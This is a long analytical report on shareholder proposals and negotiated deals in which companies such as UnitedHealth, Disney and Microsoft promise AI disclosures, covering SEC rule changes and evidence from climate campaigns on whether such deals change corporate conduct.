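# Negotiated AI disclosure: what companies published in return for an end to pressure, and whether their conduct changed

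## What is traded, and what would count as a real change

Canada's Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE) submitted a shareholder proposal for the 2024 annual meeting of UnitedHealth Group, a US health insurer, asking the company to report on its use of artificial intelligence. A shareholder proposal is a usually non-binding item that a shareholder places on the meeting's ballot. SHARE withdrew the proposal in March 2024 because UnitedHealth had agreed to produce a report in the next quarter.

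Negotiated disclosure is information that a company agrees to publish, or sometimes to give only to officials, in return for the end of a specific form of pressure. At UnitedHealth, the pressure was an upcoming vote. Elsewhere, it has been a regulator's ban or an open investigation.

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models an activist campaign as a demand, a promised reward if the company complies, and a threat of harm if it refuses. In a negotiated disclosure, the demand is for information and the reward is an end to the threat. The order of events matters a good deal. SHARE gave up the 2024 vote before it received the report, so for some months it had only a promise, and the company no longer faced the vote.

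The companies that strike these deals are either AI developers or AI users. Developers train or sell AI models, while users, including UnitedHealth, apply AI in another business, such as insurance or film. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien, 2024) reviewed 23 AI proposals at US companies. Every target in 2023 was a large technology company (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft). In 2024 the proposals reached film and television companies, a restaurant chain and UnitedHealth.

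A developer can publish what it trained a model on, which dangers it tested for and what it will do if a test goes badly, while a user can publish which decisions the software affects and who may overrule it. Demands written for one group tend not to suit the other. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companies promised to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, although they largely do not develop models.

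### What falls outside the definition

Disclosure required by law differs from negotiated disclosure because the law stays in force after the company complies. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, and the EU AI Act has a similar rule. A campaigner who accepts a promise to publish what the law already requires has usually gained nothing, so whether a promise counts as a concession can depend on when it was made. In 2024, a promise to publish a safety framework, the policy on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, was a concession. It would no longer be one from a large developer in California, because the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required such developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026.

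A deal that got a reluctant company to obey a disclosure law could still be worth having if the law is weakly enforced. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, and that the likely route to a penalty carries at most $2,500 per violation.

Companies also publish things unprompted. They may well have pressure in mind, and Baron and Diermeier's model includes steps a company takes early to make itself a less likely target. But no one gives anything up in return, so there is no bargain to judge.

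Voluntary commitments to governments are the closest comparison to negotiated disclosure. They are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them, such as those AI companies made to the White House from 2023. The only visible pressure is an implied threat of regulation, and the government keeps its power to regulate no matter what the companies do.

Not every withdrawal involves a promise, either. In April 2025 a group of faith-based investors withdrew a different UnitedHealth proposal, about the harm done by delaying or refusing payment for care. According to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth shareholders withdraw proposal pressuring company to review utilization management*, the company had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let it leave the proposal off the ballot. The SEC then issued new guidance while the investors and the company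 were still talking. Unless the company promised something in return, investors in a case like this have lost their means of pressure without getting anything for it.

### The four checks

| Check | Question | Evidence that passes | Evidence that only seems to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | Did the company publish or hand over what it promised, when it promised? | The dated document, covering each promised item | A statement that the report is coming; a report with the right title and missing contents |
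| New | Did the document add to what outsiders could already know? | Specific facts absent from earlier publications | Old policies gathered under a new cover |
| Conduct | Did the company do anything differently? | Audits, regulators' findings, changed products, figures from before and after | A description of a policy; the announcement of a committee |
| Cause | Would the change have happened without the deal? | A larger or earlier change than the company's own past, or similar companies without a deal, would predict | A change that merely came after the deal |

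The delivery check is the easiest, provided that the promise had identifiable contents. UnitedHealth's promise covered guidelines, governance structures, guardrails, limits, complaints and review mechanisms, so a reader can check the report against that list. A gap is not necessarily a breach, because the original proposal, which an investor network reproduces in PRI's *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*, allowed the company to omit anything proprietary, privileged or covered by contract. A report can also be complete but useless. Shen and colleagues warn that developers might list thousands of data sources in no order of importance, or describe them all as "publicly available online content".

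Novelty takes more work to check, because the reader has to find the older documents and compare them. The best evidence comes from developers' safety frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next and examined whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn what had changed. The eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of these changes, and gave no indication at all of 30%. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

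In one of Zhu's examples, the AI developer Google DeepMind changed a threshold for dangerous progress in AI research. The earlier version referred to a speed-up of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the next referred only to "historical rates". The announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Anyone can check this change by comparing the two texts, but Zhu's exact percentages deserve some caution. He was the only human coder and used language models to check his work, and those checks agreed less well on what counts as announced than on what had changed. A deal that yields an "updated" framework may therefore yield a weaker one, and readers are unlikely to learn this from the announcement.

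Evidence that a company's conduct has changed has to come from somewhere other than its own report, because disclosures can be inaccurate. Shen and colleagues recount that when the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content on the label. Disclosure can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. After US rules required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since over-reporting carries little risk.

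It helps to name in advance the conduct that will be measured, because otherwise almost any reorganisation can pass for change. The measure might be the share of an insurer's refusals that a human reviewer overturns, or whether a developer holds back a model that fails a test.

### Why cause needs a comparison

*Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) defines impact as a change against a baseline, in a clearly defined measure, that would not have occurred without the activity in question. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because a company that publishes an AI policy six months after a deal may have had the draft ready before the deal.

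*The impact of climate engagement*, by Heeb and Kölbel, reports a field experiment that shows why a comparison group matters. A provider of stock indices wrote to 300 companies chosen at random from 1,227, encouraging each to commit to a science-based climate target in order to stay in certain indices. After a year, 21.0% of those companies had committed, but so had 15.7% of the companies that got no letter. The letter therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points, and roughly three quarters of the companies that committed after receiving it would have done so anyway.

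AI deals are not made in large, randomly selected groups, so anyone judging one has to rely on rougher comparisons. The company's earlier publications show whether it was already disclosing more each year, in which case the deal may have added little. This comparison fails when something else happened at the same time, such as a new law or a scandal that affected the whole industry.

Comparison with similar companies that made no deal helps with that problem but creates two others. One is that those companies may also have been under pressure. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, withdrew AI proposals at Disney and Comcast, which use AI, in return for promises. Its proposal at Apple, which develops AI, went to a vote. According to SHARE, Apple's chief executive then announced better disclosure too. Comparing Disney with Apple is therefore a comparison of a deal with a vote,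 and gives little evidence of what Disney would have done without pressure.

The other problem is that companies choose whether to make a deal, and the willing ones may have been more open to begin with. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that developers that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average for transparency. A single round of scores can't show whether signing made these developers more open or whether open developers were more willing to sign. If a company had begun drafting its report before it received the proposal, that would be strong evidence against the deal as the cause, but outsiders rarely see such drafts.

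### Two expectations about what publishing does

People who strike these deals usually expect publication to change the company, partly through its effect on the company's own staff. A company that has promised to describe its complaints process needs to have one, and the employee writing the description may discover that it doesn't. Managers who have put their names to a public account then have a reason to make it true.

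The rest of the argument is that a published rule gives outsiders something to hold the company to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that publishing safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough, shows how a developer justifies its decisions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that disclosure about models a company runs only in-house would strengthen outside oversight, but concedes that developers could treat a proposed standard as a ceiling. SHARE called the disclosures expected from UnitedHealth, Disney, Comcast and Apple first steps, after which investors could press the companies to fill the gaps.

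The opposing view is that a report is the cheapest way to end the pressure. Writing one takes a few people a few weeks, while changing how an insurer handles claims costs money every day, so a sensible company would publish a report and leave its conduct unchanged. Scholars call this decoupling, a term that goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organisations adopt the structures society expects of them to gain legitimacy and resources, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. Because inspection would expose the gap, organisations minimise inspection or make it ceremonial.

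Meyer and Rowan add that outsiders such as boards, accreditors and government agencies often accept the formal structure at face value, because checking takes effort and is unsettling. A campaigner who has just announced a victory is tempted to do the same.

Zhu's finding that weakened commitments get less notice than strengthened ones fits this account, though he does not infer intent. Wan and Klyman's observation that the biggest developers rank in the middle of their transparency ranking also fits. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low place and have little incentive to earn a high one.

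*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. The second gap can occur even in honest companies. SHARE worries that a health insurer may have a human review its software's recommendations, as promised, but set performance targets that push the reviewer to accept them. Checking only whether the reviewer exists would not reveal this problem.

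There is evidence for both expectations. *Consequences of CSR reporting regulations worldwide* (Haji, Coram and Troshani, 2023) reviewed more than 130 studies of laws that require companies to report on their social and environmental record. The studies generally found that the reports stayed ceremonial, but a growing number found real effects on what companies did. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024) also reports a real effect, finding that the letter in the climate experiment cut companies' reported emissions by about 18% after four years. The letter asked for a target and threatened exclusion from an index, which is a stronger demand than a request for a report, but the result suggests that six months may be too soon to judge whether conduct has changed.

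The hopeful argument seems to depend largely on whether outsiders read the report, notice what is missing and can still press the company. In a negotiated disclosure, they have just given up their best means of doing so, although a shareholder can usually file another proposal the next year.

Suppose an insurer called Merrow Health uses software to recommend when to stop paying for home nursing. A pension fund files a shareholder proposal, then withdraws it when Merrow promises to report by the end of June where it uses AI and who reviews the results. The report appears on 20 June and covers both subjects, so it passes the delivery check. It also passes the novelty check because it reveals for the first time that software handles nursing claims and that a nurse reviews every recommended refusal.

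A year later, the state insurance regulator publishes an audit. It shows that nurses had been reviewing every refusal since long before the deal, spending about a minute on each and overturning 2% of them. Neither figure changed after the deal, so Merrow fails the conduct check and there is no change whose cause could be tested. But the fund now knows about the nurses, and it can file a new proposal asking how much time they are given for each review.

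## Building the pressure: shareholder proposals and what a company gives to avoid a vote

Merrow's pension fund could threaten the insurer with a vote because of SEC Rule 14a-8, a federal regulation. The rule requires a US public company to include an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials, the documents that let shareholders vote without attending the meeting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the shareholder must meet the eligibility and procedural requirements, and the proposal must not fall under one of the listed grounds for exclusion. Without the rule, a small shareholder who wanted a vote might have to pay to contact all the others.

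### From filing to the ballot

A shareholder can file a proposal with a small holding: $25,000 of the company's stock held for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Each shareholder may file one proposal per meeting. According to an SEC guide, the proposer must offer to meet with the company at specific times between 10 and 30 days after filing. The rule therefore gives the two sides a chance to bargain long before the vote.

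The bargaining can take months. In August 2022, a congregation of Catholic sisters filed a proposal at Microsoft asking whether its lobbying matched its stated principles on subjects including AI. By mid-November, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022), the sisters had withdrawn the proposal and Microsoft had promised new disclosures about its political activity.

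A company that doesn't want to bargain can try to keep the proposal off the ballot. It sends its reasons to SEC staff and asks whether they would object to the exclusion, which is called the no-action process. Disputes over AI proposals have often been about "ordinary business", the principle that shareholders shouldn't vote on everyday management, such as the choice of a technology. Staff make an exception for proposals that raise a wider social issue without trying to micromanage the company. The staff's answer is only advice, and companies don't always wait for it. In October 2025 a shareholder complained that Microsoft had left out two proposals that staff were still reviewing, and Microsoft (2025) responded in a supplementary filing.

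The most important AI test of this process came from the AFL-CIO's proposals for the 2024 season. The union federation's funds asked Apple to report on how it used AI in its business and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Governance Intelligence reports that the Disney version also asked about the board's role in overseeing AI. Both companies argued that this was ordinary business, and Apple also called the request micromanagement. On 3 January, SEC staff (2024) told Apple that they could not agree, and they gave Disney the same answer.

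Reuters' *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* quotes Brandon Rees, of the AFL-CIO's investment office, as saying the decisions could lead to agreements with both companies. Disney did make a deal, but Apple let its shareholders vote.

### Why a non-binding vote gives bargaining power

Apple's board won that vote, but 37.5% of the votes cast went against its advice. At Netflix, which uses AI and received a similar proposal, the figure was 43.3%. Neither board would have had to publish anything if it had lost.

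A board still has reasons to avoid such a result. Activist funds usually own a tiny part of a large company, so 40% support means big institutional investors voted with them, and those investors also vote on whether the directors keep their seats. A well-supported proposal can also return. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave a repeat proposal off the ballot for three years if the last one won less than 5% of the vote on its first appearance, 15% on its second or 25% after that. Both results in 2024 were high enough for the proposer to resubmit every year.

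Withdrawing a proposal also keeps that option open, because a proposal that never reaches a vote can't fall short of these thresholds. A proposer who expects 4% support therefore has good reason to accept a modest promise from the company.

How much a vote threatens a company depends on who owns it. Cavé and colleagues at the consultancy FTI report that the least popular AI proposal of 2024 was at Paramount, a film and television company where one shareholder held 77% of the shares. Ownership is also concentrated at the AI developers Alphabet and Meta, so support of 10–20% there probably includes many of the outside investors. Campaigners sometimes report the outside vote separately. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) quotes a proposer at Palantir, which develops data-analysis and AI software, as saying that 56% of investors other than insiders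 backed a human rights assessment there. Such a result may embarrass directors, but they can tolerate it if insiders elect them.

FTI counted 23 AI proposals filed by investors between January 2023 and June 2024. Investors withdrew three after UnitedHealth, Disney and Comcast made promises, and the other 20 went to a vote. All three companies were AI users rather than developers, and all three had received the same general request to explain how they use AI and under what guidelines. Seven companies received that request in 2024, and three of them settled. None of the other 16 proposals ended in a deal.

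Part of the explanation may be that developers had more to lose by agreeing. Many of the requests to them were for independent reports on human rights risks or misinformation, which could produce damaging findings about a main product. A cable company risks much less by describing how it uses AI. Three deals are too few to establish this, but they suggest that investors can't assume what worked at Disney will work at Meta.

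### The advisers behind the votes

Many large investors buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 AI proposals that reached a vote. Cavé and colleagues found ISS recommendations for only seven of them, and ISS supported six of those.

An adviser's support doesn't guarantee a large vote. Thirteen of the 20 votes took place in 2024, and Glass Lewis must have backed at least ten of those, yet only three proposals won more than 20% of the vote. The advisers' reasons for opposing a proposal are still useful to anyone planning one. Glass Lewis opposed a new board committee at Amazon, which investors could see as too prescriptive. Both firms opposed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on AI-generated misinformation because they judged its existing disclosure sufficient.

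The Microsoft recommendation shows how one disclosure can weaken the next demand. Once a company has published something on a subject, its board can cite it when opposing a later proposal, and the advisers may accept it as enough. The company can also ask to exclude the proposal as "substantially implemented". A campaigner who accepts a thin report may therefore help the company resist a request for a better one.

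A company's disclosure makes it harder for its rivals to defend a refusal to disclose. Rees argued that an agreement would only bring Apple and Disney into line with companies like Microsoft. The best target for a shareholder proposal is therefore a company that publishes less than its competitors.

When a company already reports on a subject, shareholders can still ask whether its policies work. The human rights proposal at Microsoft's 2025 meeting took this approach and won over 26% of the vote, although the company had already published a good deal on the subject. ADL, which opposed the proposal, says a major proxy adviser and Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported it.

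### When publishing is the cheaper choice

A company will usually prefer to publish if that costs less than either way of refusing. It can go straight to a vote, which costs *V*, or first ask to exclude the proposal, which costs *E* and succeeds with probability *q*. Trying for exclusion first therefore costs *E* + (1 − *q*)*V* on average. The company should publish if the cost of publishing, *K*, is less than both.

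The following figures are invented for illustration. Merrow Health thinks a report would cost it $400,000, including the harm from anything critics find in it. Lawyers would charge $100,000 to try to get the shareholder proposal excluded. A vote with 40% support would cost $600,000 in campaigning, executives' time and damaged relations with investors, while one with 8% support would cost $150,000.

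| Situation | Chance of exclusion | Cost of a vote | Cheapest way to refuse | Merrow's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff usually allow exclusion | 60% | $600,000 | Seek exclusion: $340,000 | Refuse |
| Staff have just rejected a similar request | 10% | $600,000 | Go straight to a vote: $600,000 | Publish |
| As above, but investors have lost interest | 10% | $150,000 | Go straight to a vote: $150,000 | Refuse |

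The second row resembles Disney's position after January 2024. In the third, the proposal is just as certain to reach the ballot, but it puts little pressure on Merrow, which no longer expects many investors to vote for it.

The sums also limit what a proposer can get. In the second row, Merrow would accept any demand that costs it less than $600,000, so a fund that settles for a summary that costs Merrow $50,000 could have asked for much more. But the fund can't see Merrow's estimates, and Merrow has an incentive to say that it can offer only the summary. The vote may also cost Merrow more than it first appears, because a company that does badly in a vote can end up publishing anyway, as Apple did.

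### How the leverage shrank

In 2021 SEC staff issued a bulletin on ordinary business and micromanagement that made it harder for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025) reports that business associations complained that a proposal no longer had to concern an issue significant to the company receiving it. A new bulletin reversed that policy in February 2025, and staff again asked whether the issue mattered to the company. This probably hurts proposals most at companies that use AI rather than develop it. A restaurant chain can argue that AI is a small part of its business, but Microsoft can hardly make that argument.

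Some proposals at developers still reached the ballot despite company objections. In January 2025 Amazon asked to exclude one on how it would meet its climate commitments while building data centres for AI, but it still appeared on the ballot (Rinkerman, 2025, *AI Proxy Wars*).

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced a larger change: they would largely stop judging companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the 2026 season. Companies could leave out a proposal on their own judgement, and a proposer who disagreed would have to sue.

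Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026), in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, conclude that companies were reluctant to use this freedom and exclude proposals without the staff's support. In their count for Glass Lewis, companies filed 48.5% fewer exclusion notices than in 2025. The number of votes fell by only about 12%, although they cite an estimate that filings of proposals fell by as much as 47%.

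That conclusion fits environmental and social proposals less well, and these include most AI proposals. If filings and exclusions both fall by about half, companies are excluding roughly the same share as before. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, reports ISS's figures for such proposals up to 30 June of each year, which show almost no change in that share:

| Environmental and social proposals | 2025 | 2026 |
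|---|---|---|
| Filed | 482 | 275 |
| Withdrawn | 132 (27%) | 54 (20%) |
| Omitted from the ballot | 111 (23%) | 59 (21%) |
| On the ballot | 239 (50%) | 162 (59%) |

The fall in withdrawals matters more to anyone seeking a deal, and most of it comes from the fall in filings. If investors had withdrawn the same share of proposals as in 2025, there would have been about 75 withdrawals in 2026. The smaller number of filings therefore accounts for about 57 of the drop of 78. The other 21 or so reflect a lower chance that any given proposal was withdrawn.

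A change in who files proposals explains part of that lower chance. By Holt and colleagues' count, groups that oppose corporate climate and diversity programmes filed 40% of environmental and social proposals in 2026, up from 29%. Companies have little reason to negotiate with these groups, because their proposals averaged about 1.6% support. A rough correction is to assume that these groups withdrew nothing, ignore omitted proposals, and subtract the groups' proposals from those that went to a vote. After that correction, the share of remaining proposals that were withdrawn still fell, from about 44% to 36%.

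Investors filed 18 AI proposals at major companies in the first half of 2026. Thirteen reached the ballot and received average support of 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. A proposal with 7.8% support can return after its first vote, but the company could exclude it after a second vote with the same result.

Support for individual proposals varies widely around the average. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, the human rights proposal received over 26%. A proposal on political and religious bias in generative AI received 0.69% at the same meeting, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*. A company deciding whether to negotiate will look at the votes on similar proposals, and the proposer should do the same.

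Lawsuits have replaced some of the lost pressure. New York City pension funds settled with the telecommunications company AT&T after it excluded their proposal on workforce diversity data, and the proposal then won 28.7% of the vote. The Nathan Cummings Foundation sued the police equipment maker Axon and settled when Axon agreed to detailed annual disclosure of its political spending. But a judge let UnitedHealth exclude a proposal about how its acquisitions affect healthcare, agreeing that the proposal was too broad and amounted to micromanagement.

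This route favours proposers who can afford lawyers, and companies seem to have noticed. Holt and colleagues found that the share of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at John Chevedden, a prolific individual proposer, nearly doubled. A union fund with an AI proposal is therefore in a stronger position than the overall figures suggest, and an individual is in a weaker one.

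### Has the bargaining moved into private talks?

Public withdrawals can fall even if the number of deals does not. Mishra suggests that the SEC's changes pushed investors to negotiate privately before filing anything. Deals reached this way don't appear in counts of proposals filed or withdrawn.

The timing is consistent with this. Filings fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025, then by 43% in the year after staff stepped back. But the figures would look the same if investors had given up on proposals they expected companies to exclude or shareholders to reject. Mishra also says companies have probably become less willing to negotiate because they expect low votes.

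That second observation is hard to reconcile with a large shift to successful private bargaining. Private requests work because investors can threaten to file a proposal, and that threat has weakened for the same reasons that public proposals have. Some deals are probably now made privately, especially at companies that have dealt with the same investors for years, but they seem unlikely to replace all the lost ones.

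Private deals are also less useful to outsiders, because only the investor who received the promise can check whether the company kept it. SHARE, by contrast, announced what UnitedHealth had promised.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Its summary, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the Commission's legal authority and has held back state law. State law and companies' own governing documents would then determine whether a proposal gets onto the ballot.

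A second change would weaken proposals that shareholders bring to the meeting but that are not in the company's proxy materials. Most shareholders vote by authorising the company's representatives to vote on their behalf. The SEC would give those representatives more freedom to use these votes on such proposals, unless the shareholder opts out.

The rule was still in force in early December. The SEC took comments until 20 November, according to the campaign page *Don’t Let the SEC Silence Shareholders!* (Protect Shareholder Voice, 2026), and on 1 December McRitchie published talking points for opponents visiting members of Congress (*Lobby Day*, 2026). *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that experts think litigation could pause even a final decision, and that some fear states would compete to offer companies the weakest rules.

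Delaware, where many public companies are incorporated, has a draft replacement. The Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft* (2026) would allow up to three non-binding proposals per meeting at companies worth at least $100 billion, two at those worth at least $50 billion and one at those worth at least $30 billion. Smaller companies would face none. A shareholder would need to own $250,000 of stock, or $1 million jointly with up to nine others, and the available slots would go to the groups with the largest holdings. The Council, a committee of the state's bar association, wants rules ready for the 2028 season, but the legislature has not yet received a bill.

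For AI deals, the limit on places for proposals could matter as much as the higher threshold. A company can now avoid a vote by persuading the proposer to withdraw. Under the draft, a withdrawal before the company fills its places could let in the next proposal on the list, so the company would have less reason to offer concessions for a withdrawal. The largest funds could still threaten companies in other ways, including campaigns against directors. The draft also would not apply to Microsoft or Apple, which are incorporated in Washington state and California.

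Some shareholders have tried to bargain for access to the ballot. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, has asked companies to keep accepting proposals if the federal rule disappears. Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, describes a settlement with Microsoft and links to NLPC's announcement. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports Microsoft's promise in the press. The promise could help shareholders with AI proposals, including NLPC (2025) itself, which used Microsoft's 2025 meeting to ask for more reporting on the data behind the company's AI products.

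Both accounts of the settlement are second-hand, so a proposer should get Microsoft's own wording before relying on the settlement. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) dates this year's meeting 8 December. If the company keeps to its December timetable, "through 2027" would protect only one more meeting, and perhaps not even that if the promise covers only proposals filed under today's rule. The protection also depends on whether Microsoft could still exclude proposals as ordinary business, and on who would decide.

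None of this pressure works on a developer whose shares the public can't buy. Investors have filed AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which are all listed. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers as private companies, which Rule 14a-8 doesn't cover. The rule applies once a developer lists on a stock market, but someone who first buys shares at the listing must hold them for at least a year before filing a proposal. Under Delaware's draft, a newly listed company would face no such proposals for five years unless its charter set an earlier date.

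## Setting expectations: what similar bargains achieved in other industries

Three deals over AI proposals are too few to show what such deals usually achieve, but investors have struck hundreds of similar ones over climate change. *From Commitment to Implementation* (Berridge and Gerson, 2024) reports that investors have filed nearly 2,700 climate proposals at US companies since 2009 and withdrawn more than a third of them in return for a commitment. Researchers have also studied chemical plants that joined voluntary programmes and mines whose owners had to report their safety records to investors.

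### How often companies kept their word

Berridge and Gerson work for Ceres, a non-profit that organises investors on climate issues. In 2021, investors withdrew 70 of the climate proposals Ceres tracked in return for commitments from the companies. Berridge and Gerson had enough information to judge 66 of these deals. Three years later, the companies had fully or mostly kept 73% of the promises, partly kept 23% and failed to keep 3%. Even if the other four deals all failed, the share fully or mostly kept would still be about 69%.

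A bigger worry is that the assessments came mainly from the shareholders who had filed the proposals, as Ceres acknowledged when it announced the results. These shareholders know best what the company promised, but they had also accepted the deal and may be reluctant to call it a failure.

Only two promises counted as unmet. Investors had asked Darden Restaurants to report on its efforts to remove deforestation from its supply chain, and three years later the filer said that talks were continuing. Bank of America had said it would stop financing fossil fuel development in the Arctic. It published this policy, so a check in the first year would have counted the promise as kept, but it later took the policy down and now applies "enhanced due diligence" to such projects instead.

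Some older evidence is more independent. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) uses the letters between TIAA-CREF, a large US pension manager, and 45 companies it contacted about governance between 1992 and 1996. TIAA-CREF reached an agreement more than 95% of the time, usually without a shareholder vote. The researchers independently verified that at least 87% of the companies had acted on what they agreed.

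They could do this partly because governance changes leave a public record. Haan explains in a 2016 *Yale Law Journal* article that a company that amends its charter or bylaws must either ask shareholders to approve the change or report it to the SEC within four business days. No such rule covers social and environmental policies, and neither side has to file the agreement itself, so outsiders may never learn exactly what the company promised. If the company later replaces a policy it posted online, they may not be able to tell whether the current version is the one it agreed to.

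AI deals have the same weakness, so outsiders will probably be able to verify fewer of them than Carleton and colleagues did. A company that keeps its promise may also have promised little. Haan reviewed settlements on corporate political spending and found that they tended to require infrequent reports covering only very large payments. Settlements increasingly called for one report a year, although the campaign group that promoted these disclosures recommended two.

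Companies also need time to act on the resolutions their shareholders pass. PRI, the investor network, tracked these resolutions and reported that implementation had reached 79.2% for the 2022 season but only 52% for 2023. Companies had yet to act on most of those passed in 2024.

### Companies that settle differ from those that refuse

Companies in the Ceres study fully or mostly implemented 73% of their negotiated commitments, compared with 61% of the 18 climate proposals that won a majority vote in 2021. Companies choose what to promise, while a majority vote can leave them with a demand they opposed to the end. For instance, several of the proposals that companies only partly implemented asked oil and gas producers to deal with emissions from the fuel they sell. The difference in rates therefore does not show that a private promise binds a company more tightly than a lost vote.

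Choice affects which companies settle as well as what they promise. *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?* (Bauer, Moers and Viehs, 2015), the largest study of withdrawals, covers more than 12,000 proposals at US companies between 1997 and 2009. Investors withdrew over 20% of them. Haan cites the study's estimate that a social or environmental proposal had a 46.8% chance of being withdrawn if an institutional investor filed it and 12.6% if anyone else did.

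Bauer and colleagues also found that companies settled less often when insiders owned more of the stock, but the link was not significant for social and environmental proposals. Founders' control may therefore not explain the lack of AI deals at Alphabet and Meta.

The type of business also seems to affect whether a company negotiates. Byrd and Cooperman (2014) studied environmental health proposals at 70 companies and found that consumer and retail companies were more likely to negotiate over product safety or chemicals in their products. *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change* (Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) examined 944 climate proposals at 343 US companies from 2009 to 2022. Companies with worse environmental ratings were more likely to let a proposal go to a vote. Investors were more likely to withdraw a request for disclosure than a request for a change in operations.

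Companies that settle tend to start with better records and face demands that are easier to meet, so comparing them with companies that refused will overstate the effect of the deal.

In the experiment with letters about climate targets, about three quarters of the companies that set a target after receiving a letter would have done so anyway. If the same were true of the 48 promises that companies fully or mostly kept in the Ceres study, the deals would have caused only about 12 of the 66 promised changes. The real number could well be higher, since a shareholder proposal puts more pressure on a company than a letter does, but a list of kept promises doesn't show how many of them the deals caused.

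### More disclosure, with little sign of different conduct

Researchers with large samples can partly correct for these differences.

In *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) followed 265 large US companies between 2010 and 2016. They counted how many of three types of climate risk each company described in an annual survey: regulation, physical damage and everything else. After an environmental shareholder proposal, the count rose by about 0.10 from an average of 2.2, or 4.6%, so it took about ten proposals to get one company to describe one more type of risk.

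The estimate accounts for permanent differences between companies, but a company that was becoming more open might also have attracted more proposals. Flammer and colleagues therefore looked at cases where one shareholder sent the same proposal to at least five companies in a season, probably without choosing each one for its openness. The estimated effect grew to 0.35, with a wide margin of error. This supports the view that the pressure caused the disclosure.

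The study's count doesn't measure the quality of the disclosure, so a vague paragraph about flooding would add as much to it as a detailed one. The study also doesn't measure whether the companies reduced any of the risks they described. Their share prices rose by about 1% more than expected around the time of the disclosure, which gives managers a reason to publish but not necessarily to do anything else.

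Diaz-Rainey and colleagues went further and measured emissions. They compared companies that received climate proposals with similar companies that didn't, from one year before the proposal to two years after:

| Change over three years | Companies with a climate proposal | Similar companies without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental rating | up 50.4% | up 30.9% | 19.5 points |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | down 8.1% | down 7.1% | 1.0 point, not statistically significant |

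The researchers leave open whether the higher ratings reflect real improvement or better publicity. Environmental ratings usually rely partly on what companies publish, so more disclosure can raise a company's rating even if its operations don't change. Emissions fell further at companies whose investors had asked for cuts (10.7%) than at those that received other climate proposals (6.2%), but chance could explain the gap.

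Two years may also be too short, since the fall in emissions after the letters about climate targets showed up over four.

David, Bloom and Hillman (2007), in *Investor activism, managerial responsiveness, and corporate social performance*, found that shareholder proposals were associated with worse social performance afterwards. They inferred that managers had diverted money and effort into resisting the investors. Managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim, but these settlements didn't improve social performance either.

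The researchers did not observe the diversion, and companies that were already getting worse may attract more proposals. Diaz-Rainey and colleagues also found better ratings, which is evidence against the idea that proposals generally do harm. But neither study gives much reason to expect a settlement to change a company's conduct.

Executive pay is a partial exception. Bauer and colleagues matched withdrawn proposals on pay with similar ones that went to a vote. Pay practices changed after the withdrawals, at least compared with companies where the proposal won few votes. US companies publish exact pay amounts every year, which makes promises about pay unusually easy to check, and the board that makes the promise also sets the pay.

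### Voluntary programmes with and without an outside check

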